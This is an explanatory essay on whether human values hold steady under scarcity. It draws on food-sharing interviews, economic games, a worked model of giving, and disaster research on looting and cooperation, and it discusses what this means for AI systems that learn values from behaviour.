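# Are human values stable under scarcity, and what should value learners assume?

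## The question and the terms needed to ask it

Human values are stable under scarcity if people keep caring about the same things, to the same degree, when food, money, time or safety run short. Psychologists, economists and disaster researchers have each studied parts of whether this is so. The question also matters to engineers who now build AI systems that infer people's values from their behavior, because behavior depends a good deal on whether people are hungry or in danger.

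The difficulty appears even in giving food to a neighbour. *An exploratory case study of food sharing practices in Caribbean countries* (Brugulat-Panés, Foley and colleagues, 2024) reports interviews with 20 people, aged 18 to 83, who shared food as part of daily life. A 64-year-old woman in Trinidad said that flooding had pushed up prices, so she now found it hard to supply her own household and share as well. But a 23-year-old in Jamaica said that people share a bit more in hurricane season, because not everybody has managed to stock up.

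Suppose a household gave food away every week in an ordinary year and stopped after a flood. It may have stopped caring about its neighbours, or it may have had nothing left to give. The interviewees disagreed about which of these explained the decline they saw around them. An 83-year-old man in Tobago blamed selfishness, saying that people don't want to share, however much they get. A young Jamaican woman said she was paying for her own schooling and could not afford to hand out food. The Trinidadian woman who blamed prices also blamed a "me-me-me generation". Past generosity may have had a material cause too, since before refrigeration a family with surplus food had to share it or watch it spoil. All 20 interviewees already shared food and were describing habits from memory, so the interviews cannot establish how much sharing fell. They do show that the same change in behaviour can easily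 be explained either by a change in values or by a lack of means.

Writers on crisis have long told two stories, one in which social life breaks down and one in which hardship brings people together. In line with the first, *Scarcity mindset reduces empathic responses to others' pain* cites findings that people who feel short of something loosen their moral standards, break norms and share less. In line with the second, *Can household water sharing advance water security?* describes the period just after a disaster as one of high cooperation across social groups, and *Out of our control* quotes survivors of Cyclone Yasi in Australia who found that neighbours normally "cocooned" in their homes had begun to work together.

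### Scarcity, values and helping

Scarcity means having less of a resource than one needs. Because it is relative to need, as *Scarcity and Cooperation* also stresses, a well-paid parent can be short of time, and two families on the same income can differ in whether they are short of money. Scarcity is acute when it is sudden or temporary and chronic when it lasts. *Family responses to resource scarcity* (Hosany and Hamilton, 2022), which calls the acute kind "situational", points out that researchers study the two differently. An experimenter can make a comfortable person briefly short of something in a laboratory, whereas studies of chronic scarcity usually rely on income or childhood circumstances. A result about one may therefore not hold for the other. The two also interact. When faced with a new shortage, families who had long had little cut consumption and relied on relatives and government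 services, while better-off families were more likely to spend money to cope, for instance by paying for child care.

A shock is a sudden event, such as an earthquake, flood or war, that destroys resources or safety. It usually brings acute scarcity, and chronic scarcity too if it takes away the boat or field a family lives off.

Values are what a person cares about and how much weight they give each thing, as distinct from any single choice. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz, whose theory dominates the field, defines them as goals that hold across situations and guide a person's life. Economists more often speak of preferences, which they infer from people's choices. Scharfbillig, Cieciuch and Davidov (2024) point out in *One and the same?* that the psychological approach allows the link between a goal and a behaviour to vary with context, while the economic approach assumes a fixed relation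 between preferences and outcomes. If a mother who cares about her neighbours keeps the last of the rice for her children, she has not changed her values in Schwartz's sense, but an economist who had recorded only how much rice she gave away might conclude that she had become less altruistic.

Scharfbillig and his co-authors also measured both values and economic preferences in the same people, 212 in Poland and 127 students in Germany. The two correlated in the expected directions, but only weakly or moderately. These were small convenience samples, but both measures were questionnaires, which would tend to make values and preferences look more alike, so the gap between them is probably real. Neither discipline treats values as fixed. *Changing Personal Values through Value-Manipulation Tasks* describes them as relatively stable but able to change over a lifetime or in response to a deliberate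 intervention.

Prosocial behaviour consists of acts that benefit others, such as sharing, helping, cooperating and volunteering. This definition goes by consequences, but other definitions do not. Pfattheicher, Nielsen and Thielmann (2021), in *Prosocial behavior and altruism*, found that only 70 of 273 articles in four leading psychology journals defined prosocial behaviour or altruism. Some of the definitions they collected require an intention to help, and others require only that society approves of the act. Praying in private for a sick friend is prosocial if the test is intention, but if the test is consequences, it is prosocial only if the friend benefits. Defining prosocial behaviour by its consequences leaves motives open, which is useful because motives are often mixed. In *Acceptability and use of ready-to-use supplementary food compared to corn–soy blend*, Haitian households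 that passed on part of their food rations gave several reasons: neighbours had fed them before and might again, they felt sorry for people with nothing to cook, or they feared ill will if they refused.

Parochialism is favouring one's own group over outsiders when helping or sharing. *National parochialism is ubiquitous across 42 nations around the world* reports an experiment in which 18,411 people played a two-player game where each player does better by holding back, but both do better if both cooperate than if neither does. People cooperated more with compatriots than with foreigners, and to a similar degree in all 42 countries. Parochialism complicates any count of good deeds, because hardship may redirect help without reducing it. Several of the Caribbean interviewees had narrowed their sharing to family and trusted friends. Their generosity would seem to disappear if a researcher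 counted only gifts to strangers, but might seem unchanged if the researcher counted only gifts to relatives.

### Three games

Much of the evidence on this question comes from games played for money or points. The amounts given here come from *Cooperative and conformist behavioural preferences predict the dual dimensions of political ideology*; other experimenters use different ones.

In the dictator game, one player receives 100 points and decides how many to give to a second player. The second player cannot respond, so the giver can expect nothing back.

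In the trust game, two players start with 50 points each. The first may give all 50 to the second, and the experimenter triples them to 150. The second player then decides how much of the 150, if any, to send back.

In the public goods game, four players each start with 100 points and decide at the same time how much to put into a common pot, which the experimenter doubles and divides equally among them. Each point in the pot therefore earns the group two points but returns only half a point to the player who gave it.

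A transfer in the trust game may come from kindness or from hope of a return. *The role of future planning, patience, and risk tolerance for prospective reciprocity* separates the two by subtracting what a person gave in the dictator game from what the same person gave in the trust game, and treats the difference as a strategic investment in the partner. The distinction matters after a disaster, which may change people's beliefs about whether a neighbour can repay them without changing how they feel about the neighbour.

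### Five reasons why behaviour may change

A household that shares more or less food under hardship may do so for at least five reasons.

1. It has fewer resources. A woman in Grenada used to buy and cook ten pounds of rice; at the new prices she bought four, and her own family had to eat first.
2. Other people need more. This is the Jamaican account of hurricane season, in which the same concern for neighbours produces a larger gift because more of them are short.
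3. Its expectations of others have changed. A mother and daughter in Trinidad said that rising crime made people keep to themselves, since they no longer knew whom to trust. Expectations can also push the other way, if a family thinks it will soon need its neighbours' help.
4. Its choices have become less reliable. Choice reliability is how consistently a person picks the option they value more, and hunger, fear or exhaustion may lower it. Unreliable choices drift towards chance: a person who nearly always shared will share less often, and one who almost never did will share more often, though neither cares more or less than before.
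5. Its values have changed. The family now gives its neighbours' welfare less weight than it did, or more.

Only the last of these is a change in what people care about, but the other four can produce the same behaviour. They can also offset one another. A flood that halves what a household can spare while doubling the need next door may leave its giving unchanged, so steady behaviour does not prove that values are steady. Interpreting a study of hardship therefore requires knowing which of the five its design held fixed. A dictator game, for example, gives everyone the same 100 points and removes any prospect of repayment, but it cannot make those points worth the same to a hungry player as to a well-fed one.

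### Learning values from behaviour

A value learner is an AI system that infers what people value from their choices, ratings or words. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer supplies a reward function, a rule that assigns a numerical score to what happens, and the system learns by trial and error which behaviour scores highest. This works well for chess, where a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, but it is much less clear what score to give a robot for scrambling an egg.

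Inverse reinforcement learning works backwards, from a person's behaviour to a reward function that could explain it. The researcher describes the situations the person was in, the actions open to them and where each action tends to lead. An algorithm then starts with a candidate reward function, works out how someone maximising it would behave, and adjusts it until that behaviour matches the person's as closely as possible. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe what they believe is the largest published application, in which researchers used 110 million Google Maps trips to estimate how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. Recommendations based on these estimates improved route quality by 16 to 24 per cent.

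The reason to recover a reward function rather than copy behaviour is that the reward function should still apply when conditions change. Economists have used a closely related method for the same purpose. Denmark has long taxed new cars very heavily, and the tax has varied so little that past data could hardly show what a lower one would do. Researchers therefore estimated buyers' preferences from their choices under the high tax, then computed what the same buyers would do under other rates. A value learner that observes people in good years and acts for them in a bad one extrapolates in the same way. It has to assume that their preferences carry over, and it must have identified the right ones, even though several reward functions can explain the same behaviour, as Rawat and Rust note.

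*GIFT* (Amin, Dennler and Bobu, 2026) gives a small example of how this goes wrong. A person shows a robot how to move a coffee cup while keeping it away from a laptop. The robot may learn "avoid laptops" when the person meant "avoid liquids near things that water can damage", because the demonstrations fit both rules. The household that shared its rice poses the same problem. Its behaviour in a year of plenty fits "give the neighbours some rice every week" and "give away what is left once the children have eaten" equally well. The two rules lead to different actions only when rice runs short, which is when a mistake would do most harm.

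Most chatbots learn from human ratings instead. People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and further training steers the chatbot towards answers that the reward model scores highly. Ratings are behaviour too, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists fatigue, culture, instructions and interface design among the things that alter them. The trained system may then produce answers unlike any the raters saw. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) treats this mismatch as a source of error distinct from having too little data, and recommends collecting ratings on material closer to what the system will produce in use. By the same reasoning, more ratings from comfortable people may do little to improve a system that will advise people in a famine.

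*Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) examines 94 papers on value alignment, the attempt to make AI systems act in accordance with human values. Coders recorded what each paper assumed about values. They found that 79 per cent neither defined nor described values, 82 per cent used preferences as a stand-in for them, and 53 per cent treated values as static. The sample came from papers that cite four well-known works on training AI assistants or learning from human feedback, so a heavy reliance on preferences was likely from the start. The 53 per cent figure is very unreliable, because the coders' agreement on whether a paper treated values as static was only 51 per cent, compared with 86 per cent on whether it took values to be preferences or principles.

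The finding about preferences is more robust, and it fits an earlier critique. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan et al., 2024) argued that the dominant practice treats preferences as an adequate representation of human values. A learner built that way can't distinguish between the five reasons. If a household's choices are its values, then a family that stops sharing after a flood has changed its values by definition, regardless of what happened to the price of rice. If the learner also assumes that values never change, it has to treat the flood year as noise or average it with the good years, and that average doesn't describe the household in either period.

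## How unchanged values can produce changed behaviour

A household may give less after a flood even if its values stay the same. A small model shows how far its giving can fall, and what an observer would need to know to avoid mistaking the fall for a loss of concern.

### A model of giving

A woman has an income y. She gives g to a neighbour and keeps x = y − g. She needs an amount s, the subsistence level, before she can spare anything, and the neighbour already has e. She chooses the gift that makes her utility U as large as possible:

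U = (1 − w) ln(x − s) + w ln(g + e)

The weight w, between 0 and 1, measures how much she cares about the neighbour relative to herself, and is the only part of the model that represents her values. The natural logarithm, ln, rises more and more slowly, so an extra unit matters most to whoever has least. It also falls steeply as x approaches s, which keeps her from giving away what she needs to live on.

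To find the best gift, consider what happens if she gives slightly more. Each extra unit costs her (1 − w)/(y − g − s) in utility and gains her w/(g + e) through the neighbour. At the best gift the cost and the gain are equal, so

(1 − w)(g + e) = w(y − g − s)

and collecting the terms in g gives

g = w(y − s) − (1 − w)e

If the right-hand side is negative, she gives nothing. When the neighbour has nothing, she gives away a fraction w of whatever she has above subsistence.

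Economists call this form of utility Stone–Geary and normally use it to study spending on necessities. In *A Kuhn–Tucker model for behaviour in dictator games*, Moffatt and Zevallos (2021) fitted a close relative of it to the choices of 69 students, each of whom divided money with a stranger 18 times. Students could only give in half the tasks and only take in the other half. They gave nothing in 88 per cent of the giving tasks. In the fitted model, this is mostly explained by a high minimum that students wanted for themselves, rather than by plain selfishness. That minimum was about £10 on average, and students started the giving tasks with at most £10. They split money above the minimum roughly equally.

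The estimate of the minimum deserves some caution. To fit the model, Moffatt and Zevallos had to tie the minimum for oneself to the minimum for the other person, so that one rose as the other fell. 22 of the 69 students kept or took as much as they could every time, which a high minimum and a low concern for others would explain equally well. Students would settle for £1.65 less in the taking tasks, presumably because taking made them feel guilty, so the minimum was not the amount they needed to survive.

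### When the giver has less

Suppose the woman has w = 0.2 and s = 50, and her neighbour has nothing. At an income of 100, she has 50 to spare and gives a fifth of it, which is 10. If a flood cuts her income to 60, she has 10 to spare and gives 2. Her income has fallen by 40 per cent and her giving by 80 per cent, although w has not changed.

An observer who ignored subsistence would divide each gift by her income, infer a w of 0.10 before the flood and 0.033 after it, and wrongly conclude that her concern for others had fallen by two thirds.

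Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Stoop (2017) studied a similar problem outside the laboratory in *Are the Rich More Selfish than the Poor*. They deliberately misdelivered envelopes to rich and poor households in a Dutch city, varying the contents to work out why people returned them. In the raw data, the rich behaved more prosocially. After adjusting for the pressures of poverty and for an extra euro being worth more to poorer people, the researchers found no difference in social preferences. However, they compared different households rather than the same households before and after a loss, and their conclusion depends on how accurate the adjustment is.

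Two observations determine the woman's w and s exactly, provided that neither changes. Her giving falls by 8 when her income falls by 40, so w = 8/40 = 0.2. At an income of 100 she gives 10, which is a fifth of 50, so her subsistence level s is 100 − 50 = 50. These two observations can't test the model, because a straight line can pass through any two points. A third observation can, since she should give 6 at an income of 80 if the model is right.

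The test needs precise data. A rival account could have no subsistence level and a w that falls linearly with income, from 0.10 at an income of 100 to 0.033 at 60. At an income of 80, it predicts a gift of 5.3 and the subsistence account predicts 6, a difference few field researchers could detect. Data from a richer year would separate the two accounts better, since at an income of 120 the rival predicts 16 and the subsistence account predicts 14.

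A researcher could instead estimate subsistence directly, from household size and the price of rice. The table shows the w she would infer from the same gifts if true subsistence were 50 and she ignored it, estimated it correctly or was off by 5.

| Income | Gift | w if subsistence is ignored | w if estimated at 45 | w if estimated at 50 | w if estimated at 55 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.22 |
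| 80 | 6 | 0.075 | 0.17 | 0.20 | 0.24 |
| 60 | 2 | 0.033 | 0.13 | 0.20 | 0.40 |

The mistake hardly matters at an income of 100, but at 60 it determines the result. With the low estimate, the flood seems to have made the woman less caring, and with the high one, it seems to have nearly doubled her concern. An accurate measure of what people need is therefore most important when interpreting observations made under hardship.

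*Awakening of the Rational Man*, by Biener and Landmann, explains that economists usually call a trait stable if its level stays constant, whereas psychologists require only that people keep their rank order. But a change in income can alter how people rank in giving even when their values stay the same. Suppose one woman has w = 0.2 and needs 20, while another has w = 0.4 but needs 50 because she has more children. At an income of 100, they give 16 and 20. At 60, they give 8 and 4, so the woman who cares more now gives less.

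### When the neighbour needs more

If the first woman's income stays at 100 and her neighbour has 10 of his own, she gives him 0.2 × 50 − 0.8 × 10 = 2. If a flood takes his 10, she gives 10. An observer who had not noticed his loss would estimate her w at 0.33 after the flood and conclude that the flood had made her kinder.

If the same flood also cuts her income to 60, the effects of the two losses cancel out and she still gives 2. But that is now 20 per cent of what she can spare, up from 4 per cent. Both kinds of loss seem to matter in practice. In games played in Vanuatu after a cyclone, people who had lost property gave less and people who had seen others in distress gave more.

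The model also predicts that her gift can rise when both lose the same amount. If she starts with 100 and he with 10, and each loses 10, her gift rises from 2 to 8. This happens for any giver with w below one half, as long as the gift is above zero, because the neighbour's loss then changes the gift more than the giver's own loss does. Other theories of fixed preferences disagree about this case. Chowdhury and Jeon, in *Impure Altruism or Inequality Aversion*, point out that if people dislike inequality, giving should stay the same or fall when giver and recipient both become richer, but if people also enjoy the act of giving, it should rise. So even if values are stable, we need to know what kind of values they are to predict whether a shared loss will raise or lower giving.

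Hardship can also hide values altogether. At an income of 60, with a neighbour who has 10, the woman gives nothing, and neither would anyone else in her position with w up to 0.5. Someone who cared about her neighbour as much as herself would therefore behave the same way as someone who did not care at all.

### What the observer has to assume

These inferences work only if something stays constant. An observer who lets w vary freely with income can fit any set of gifts. With no subsistence level, weights of 0.10, 0.075 and 0.033 reproduce the gifts of 10, 6 and 2, but they don't predict how much the woman would give at an income of 70.

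Fixing w and letting s vary is no better. Suppose her concern, w, really does halve to 0.1 while her income stays at 100, so she gives 5. An observer who insists that w is still 0.2 can explain this by assuming that her subsistence level, s, has risen to 75. Records of her giving cannot distinguish these explanations. Theorems on inverse reinforcement learning give a general form of this problem.

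Biener and Landmann faced this ambiguity even though they had better data than most. They were surveying 2,352 villagers in the Philippines when Typhoon Haiyan struck in 2013, and questioned 1,286 of them before the storm and 1,066 after it. Those questioned afterwards scored lower on reciprocity, agreeing less with statements such as "If I help others, I expect that they will thank me nicely". The storm is the most likely cause because the researchers had chosen villages and households at random, although damage forced them to drop some of the worst-hit places. But they suggest that the villagers may have had fewer resources, which would increase competition and make it harder to pool risks. The typhoon could therefore have changed the villagers' answers without changing what they valued.

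### The case for assuming stable tastes

The economists Stigler and Becker made the best-known argument for holding tastes constant in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum* (1977). They took the old saying that there is no arguing about tastes to mean that tastes are like the Rocky Mountains, which will still be there next year and are the same for everybody. This is a stronger claim than the giving model requires, since the model only needs one woman's w to stay the same over time, and her neighbour's can differ.

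Stigler and Becker's argument for treating tastes as stable is mainly about method. Economists who explain a change in behaviour by a change in tastes stop investigating. Ruling out that explanation makes them keep looking for changes in prices or incomes, including hidden ones. Stigler and Becker accepted that nobody could prove their thesis directly and asked readers to judge it by its usefulness.

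Their example of music shows what they meant by a hidden price. People who hear a lot of good music tend to want more of it. Stigler and Becker argued that this happens because listening builds skill, not because taste changes, as is usually assumed. A skilled listener gets more appreciation from an hour of music, which lowers the hidden price of appreciation, so people consume more of it with the same tastes. Stigler and Becker explained habit in a similar way. Learning new routines takes time and effort, so people keep their old ones through a temporary change in conditions and alter them if the change is permanent. Under scarcity, a family may likewise go on sharing through a bad month and stop during a bad decade, though it cares about its neighbours equally in both.

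The method works well for the flood because an observer using it would check the price of rice and the state of the neighbour's house, and so discover s and e. Its weakness is that skill at appreciating music is about as hard to observe as a taste for it. An investigator who can posit hidden prices can explain almost any behaviour without a change in tastes, just as raising s to 75 made the behaviour consistent with a constant w. Stigler and Becker answered that prices and incomes have to obey rules, such as demand falling when the price rises, whereas changing tastes provide "endless degrees of freedom".

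Payment sometimes appears to reduce the behaviour it rewards. In a field experiment with 1,261 prospective blood donors in Kansas City and Denver, people with a strong record of donating were less likely to give blood if offered payment. More recent results are mixed. Sethi, in *Sam Bowles on Endogenous Preferences*, cites one study in which modest payments raised Covid vaccination rates in Sweden and an American trial in which incentives had negative effects on vaccine-hesitant people. A defender of stable tastes could say that payment spoils what the donor wanted, such as the feeling of having been generous. This may well be true, but the explanation relies on another quantity that nobody has measured.

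### The case that circumstances shape tastes

Bowles (1998), in *Endogenous Preferences*, granted that assuming fixed tastes gives economists a common framework and discourages ad hoc explanations, but he denied that the assumption is realistic. He reviewed evidence that markets, jobs and schools shape what people want, and noted that Becker himself had later complained of a welfare system that "corrupts the values transmitted to children".

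Bowles also offered a way to tell a changed preference from a changed constraint. If people have only responded to their situation, their behaviour should return to normal once the situation does, but a changed preference will also affect how they behave in new situations. One Swedish study followed workers from 1968 to 1974, when many employers were redesigning jobs. Workers whose jobs became more passive also became more passive in their leisure and in politics, where the new job rules did not apply.

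An experiment on cooperation came closer to a clean test. Groups of five played a public goods game for eight rounds. Some played the standard version, in which contributing goes against the player's own interest, and others played a modified version in which it served that interest. Everyone then played the standard version for seven more rounds. Among the groups allowed to talk, those that had started with the modified version contributed less in these rounds than those that had played the standard version throughout, although both faced the same rules and payoffs. They also reported thinking less about fairness.

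The equivalent for the giving model is to wait until the woman's income is back at 100, her needs are back at 50 and her neighbour again has nothing. If she gives 10, w either never changed or has recovered. If she gives 5, w has halved, unless something else about her situation has changed.

Much of Bowles's evidence is about conditions other than scarcity, such as having a boss. Some of it also does not involve changed values. In one set of experiments, people offered less to a partner when they had earned their role through a quiz and the instructions described the game as an exchange. Bowles took this kind of result to mean that market-like settings bring out a selfish response that people already have. His argument makes it plausible that hardship could change values, but does not establish that hardship does so.

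Even a short spell of hardship may be enough to start changing people's values. Bowles cites an experiment in which less than four hours of assigned tasks changed people's stated beliefs about the individual and society. He acknowledged that nobody knew how long such traits persisted once the setting that produced them had gone. For the flood, a constant w is still a reasonable starting assumption, mainly because observations made after recovery could prove it wrong.

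### What the model leaves out

The woman in the model knows her income, thinks only about today, and gives without any hope of being repaid. If she instead expected a worse month ahead and put 10 aside for it, she would behave as though subsistence were 60, and her gift at an income of 100 would fall from 10 to 8.

The model also leaves out norms, and experiments contradict it in a case where norms probably matter. If one unit is moved from the woman to the neighbour before she decides, so that she has 99 and he has 1, her gift should fall from 10 to 9, and both should end up with the same amounts as before. *Welfare-Based Altruism* (Breitmoser and Vorjohann, 2018) reports that every experiment it reviews on this prediction contradicts it, because people reduce their giving by less than the amount transferred. In some dictator games, about half of the participants will also leave if the recipient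 won't find out, including many who would have given generously had they stayed. Such people give partly because someone expects them to, and a flood could change those expectations without changing how much anyone cares about others.

Breitmoser and Vorjohann propose that people judge outcomes against a reference point, roughly what each party counts as normal. A giver gives less when her own reference point is higher and more when the recipient's is higher. They tested the idea on about 6,500 decisions by 981 people in 83 versions of the dictator game. It predicted choices better than a standard model of altruism did in experiments they had not used to fit it. This is good evidence that stable preferences can explain behaviour that looks inconsistent. It also suggests a difference between acute and chronic scarcity that the simple model misses. A woman whose income has fallen from 100 to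 60 will give less than someone who has always lived on 60 if she still regards 100 as normal, even if both have the same needs and care equally about their neighbours.

Finally, the example assumes that the woman never makes mistakes. Suppose instead she misjudges what she can afford, aiming 4 too high half the time and 4 too low the other half. At an income of 100 she gives 14 or 6, which still averages 10. At 60 she gives 6 or 0, because she cannot give less than nothing, so her average gift is 3 instead of 2. An observer who knew her income and needs exactly would infer that w had risen from 0.2 to 0.3.

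## What people do in the days and months after a disaster

The giving model does not predict whether people who have all suffered the same flood will help each other more or less. Since about 1950, sociologists have visited places struck by floods, tornadoes and earthquakes to find out. They usually found that people near the damage rescued, fed and sheltered one another, and that looting was rare. But there are well-documented exceptions, and the one with the best data on motives, in Chile, involved a real shortage of food and cash.

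### How researchers study disasters

The American military paid for much of the early research. It wanted to know how civilians might react to a nuclear or biological attack, and peacetime disasters were the closest thing anyone could observe. The encyclopedia article *Disaster Research* describes the key project, which the National Opinion Research Center ran at the University of Chicago from 1950 to 1954. *Altruism and its relationship to resilience during disaster* (Van Brown and Vollman, 2026) reports that officials assumed civilians would panic, turn on one another or freeze. Most of the early studies found survivors helping each other and adapting well, a result that is more credible because it contradicted what the sponsors expected.

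Charles Fritz, who worked on the Chicago project, went further and asked why large disasters "produce such mentally healthy conditions" (*Disasters and Mental Health*, written in 1961 and published in 1996). That was too optimistic as a general rule. After Chile's 2010 earthquake, 23.9 per cent of people in the hard-hit region around Concepción had post-traumatic stress disorder, compared with 6.5 per cent in the region around Santiago, according to figures cited in Dussaillant and Guzmán's *Trust via disasters*. People can evidently help their neighbours while suffering badly themselves.

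The sociologists Enrico Quarantelli, Russell Dynes and Eugene Haas founded the Disaster Research Center in 1963, and by 1993 it had carried out more than 535 field studies. Its teams try to arrive before memories fade and people throw away papers. After Hurricane Katrina struck the American Gulf Coast on 29 August 2005, the center sent eight researchers. *Disaster Realities in the Aftermath of Hurricane Katrina* (Barsky, Trainor and Torres, 2006) describes the 64 interviews that three of them conducted in Louisiana in late September. The three spoke to evacuees in a Baton Rouge shelter and a Holiday Inn, to residents and volunteers, and to police, Red Cross workers and government officials. They also took photographs and collected maps and briefings.

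The team chose people who seemed likely to know something and asked them to suggest others. Their accounts help show what happened and how people understood it, but they are poor evidence of how common anything was. Someone who looted a shop may not want to talk. Also, nobody had interviewed the same people before the storm.

### Panic, passivity and abandoned duties

Quarantelli (1993), in *Human and Group Behavior in the Emergency Period of Disasters*, distinguished panic from fear. Nearly everyone in a disaster is afraid, but few people run wildly or break down. He thought people panic only in the unusual case where they see a sudden threat to their lives in a small space, believe they can still escape, and expect no help from those around them. A nightclub fire might meet these conditions, but a flood or an earthquake across a whole town seldom does.

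Even nightclub fires can be more orderly than people assume. In 1977, a fire killed many patrons at the Beverly Hills Supper Club in Kentucky. Investigators' findings contradicted British newspaper reports that blamed panic, according to *Common Misconceptions about Disasters* (Auf der Heide, 2004). Staff with no fire training fought the blaze, led people out and went back for more, and 76 per cent of surviving patrons said that staff had helped them. Patrons who died may have had a different experience, but a British study of 952 building fires also found little antisocial behaviour. About 5 per cent of the more than 2,000 people in that study had done something that increased their own danger.

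Survivors also do much of the rescue work. After a tornado in Wichita Falls, Texas, in 1979, 59 per cent of the uninjured people interviewed had helped someone else within minutes. Only 13 per cent of those rescued recognised their rescuer as a member of an emergency organisation. After the Tangshan earthquake in China in 1976, 200,000 to 300,000 people freed themselves and then carried out 80 per cent of the rescues of others.

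Quarantelli estimated that survivors' efforts usually account for over 90 per cent of victims rescued, but that may be too high. In four American disasters that Auf der Heide lists, bystanders carried out between 29 and 67 per cent of search and rescue. Part of the gap could come from definitions, since a victim's relatives may not count as bystanders.

Quarantelli also found that officials rarely abandon their posts to look after their families, although the conflict distresses them. He was most confident about senior staff and people whose work is plainly necessary in a crisis. But during Katrina, emergency telephone operators in New Orleans left their phones as water rose around their building.

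### Looting and other crime

Quarantelli (1994) reported in *Looting and Antisocial Behavior in Disasters* that 70 to 90 per cent of people in a disaster area usually hear stories of looting, although a typical disaster produces few cases and often none. The looters tended to be outsiders who took things of little value, often as souvenirs.

Some surveys suggest more looting than the isolated incidents that Quarantelli described. *Consumption insurance vs. criminal know how* (Sepúlveda and Ormeño, 2011) cites studies in which 9 per cent of households reported looting after tornadoes in Arkansas in 1952, and 8 per cent after floods in Pennsylvania in 1972. The Arkansas figure counts people who had lost property and thought that looters might have taken it. It is probably too high, since a tornado can also carry property away, but even half that rate would be well above what Quarantelli described.

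Recorded crime often falls after a disaster. Auf der Heide reports that when Hurricane Betsy struck New Orleans in 1965, major crimes were 26 per cent lower than in the same month a year earlier, and burglaries fell from 617 to 425. Police who are busy with rescues may record fewer offences, but Quarantelli doubted that this could explain a fall in nearly every kind of crime, and pointed out that surveys of residents did not show a surge of victims either.

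*Effects of Natural Hazards on Spatio-Temporal Patterns of Crime* (Jevtic, Gall and colleagues, 2024), a much broader and less reassuring study, compared American crime rates before and after natural hazards between 1991 and 2018. Crime fell in winter weather, which probably kept offenders at home, and rose after severe storms. It also tended to rise after events that did $15 million to $55 million of direct property damage, but not after catastrophes. Catastrophes may bring in more soldiers and aid, or make people feel more united. They may also leave police less able to keep records, so that crimes go uncounted.

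Some harms after a disaster are less visible than public looting. Van Brown and Vollman cite research that found more violence against women by their partners after disasters, which a field team walking the streets would easily miss.

### Where looting spread

After Hurricane Hugo hit St. Croix, in the US Virgin Islands, in September 1989, hundreds of heavily armed military police and FBI agents arrived to stop the looting, according to a newspaper story from the time, *Pentagon Reports Looting in Hugo's Wake*. Quarantelli, who doubted most reports of looting, accepted this one. The looting looked like that of a riot, in which local people loot openly and in groups, and many of their neighbours approve. He normally drew a sharp line between this and looting in disasters, where individuals steal in private and everyone condemns them.

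Researchers have blamed the extent of the destruction, ineffective officials, a corrupt police force, high crime before the storm and deep inequality. Nobody can tell from one island which of these possible causes mattered most.

Hurricanes Irma and Maria provided a partial second test in 2017. Louis-Charles, Aguirre and Kitnurse interviewed 68 people in the US Virgin Islands, including members of 30 households, two months after Maria. A third of the households believed there had been looting, because they remembered earlier hurricanes. None of them had suffered a burglary or knew a neighbour who had. Thirty households is a small sample. If burglars had broken into 5 per cent of homes, a random sample of 30 would still have about a one in five chance of including no victims. Also, the business owners the researchers describe were on St. Thomas and St. John, not St. Croix.

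Police data from the islands showed that burglaries rose for four months after the storms and then fell sharply. Louis-Charles and colleagues think that people were taking what they needed to survive until aid arrived. The timing fits this explanation, but the data do not show what the burglars took. A strict curfew and the early arrival of the National Guard may also have prevented a repeat of 1989.

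In New Orleans, police had made 237 arrests at a temporary jail for looters by 28 September 2005, about a month after Katrina. Barsky and colleagues compared this with the 48.7 thefts and burglaries a day recorded in the city in 2004, and suggested that such crime had fallen. The comparison is weak because many crimes never lead to an arrest, most residents had left, and officers sometimes chose to ignore looting. The interviews also leave it unclear whether looting fell, because one officer said that most of it took place in the first week and another said that it was low then and rose when the city reopened.

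The evidence on violence is better. Brezina and Kaufman (2008), in *What Really Happened in New Orleans?*, used a survey of 680 randomly selected evacuees, taken within two weeks of the storm. Most people who had stayed in the city reported no threat of violence, including most of those who had spent time in the Superdome or the Convention Center, the crowded refuges where the worst stories were set. There was also no evidence that people who stayed had faced more threats overall than those who got out in time. Many people may still have had frightening experiences, but the city was not generally violent.

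### Taking food and stealing televisions

After a disaster, some people loot shops for things they need to survive, while others take valuables. Both kinds of looting happened in New Orleans. *Looters Make Off with Merchandise* mentions food, dry socks and nappies, as well as jewellery, alcohol and weapons. Barsky and colleagues asked how common each kind was and got contradictory answers. A railway police officer guessed that 75 per cent of looters took things they needed to stay alive, while an evacuee put the figure at 20 per cent. Neither had counted, and police and residents disagreed about what counted as a necessity.

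Some of the thefts also helped other people. Residents took water trucks from the local plant and drove around giving out water, and many people who admitted taking goods said they had shared them. A crime record would include the theft of the trucks but not the help they were used to provide.

Better evidence on motives comes from Chile, where a magnitude 8.8 earthquake struck on 27 February 2010. It came just before most workers were paid, closed many banks, and cut off power and roads. Journalists in Constitución reported that prices for flour and other groceries had risen by as much as 200 per cent. Dussaillant and Guzmán recount that people in Concepción broke into shops to find food and soon moved on to televisions and stereos. Looters in the metropolitan area hit 57 large premises, including supermarkets, banks and pharmacies, and the government called in the army after 36 hours.

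The distinction mattered to Chileans at the time. Han's *Earthquake in Chile* describes a television reporter asking people with milk and bottled water whether this was robbery, vandalism or necessity. When he saw young people carrying a refrigerator, he told them it was robbery.

Sepúlveda and Ormeño tried to separate these motives statistically. If looters were short of food, looting should be most common where the earthquake did the most damage and people had the fewest resources. If they wanted to profit from the lack of police, it should be most common where there were already many practised thieves. The researchers asked mayors' offices whether anyone had looted a supermarket in the week after the earthquake, and 9 per cent of 197 municipalities said yes. Looting was more likely in poor, urban and badly damaged places, and where banks had closed. Past property crime did not predict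 looting once the researchers allowed for these other factors.

Burglaries of shops and other non-residential buildings, by contrast, were most common where burglary had been common the year before, and neither poverty nor earthquake damage predicted them. Sepúlveda and Ormeño concluded that supermarket looters were mostly law-abiding people in temporary need, and that most other looting was ordinary crime.

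This fits the account in which behaviour changes because people have fewer resources, not because they care less about other people's property. But 9 per cent is only about 18 municipalities, a small number for separating so many causes. The data also describe municipalities rather than individuals. Looters in a poor town were not necessarily its poorest residents, and Dussaillant and Guzmán report that the looters in Concepción came from a range of economic backgrounds. Some people probably took necessities such as milk first, then returned for goods such as televisions.

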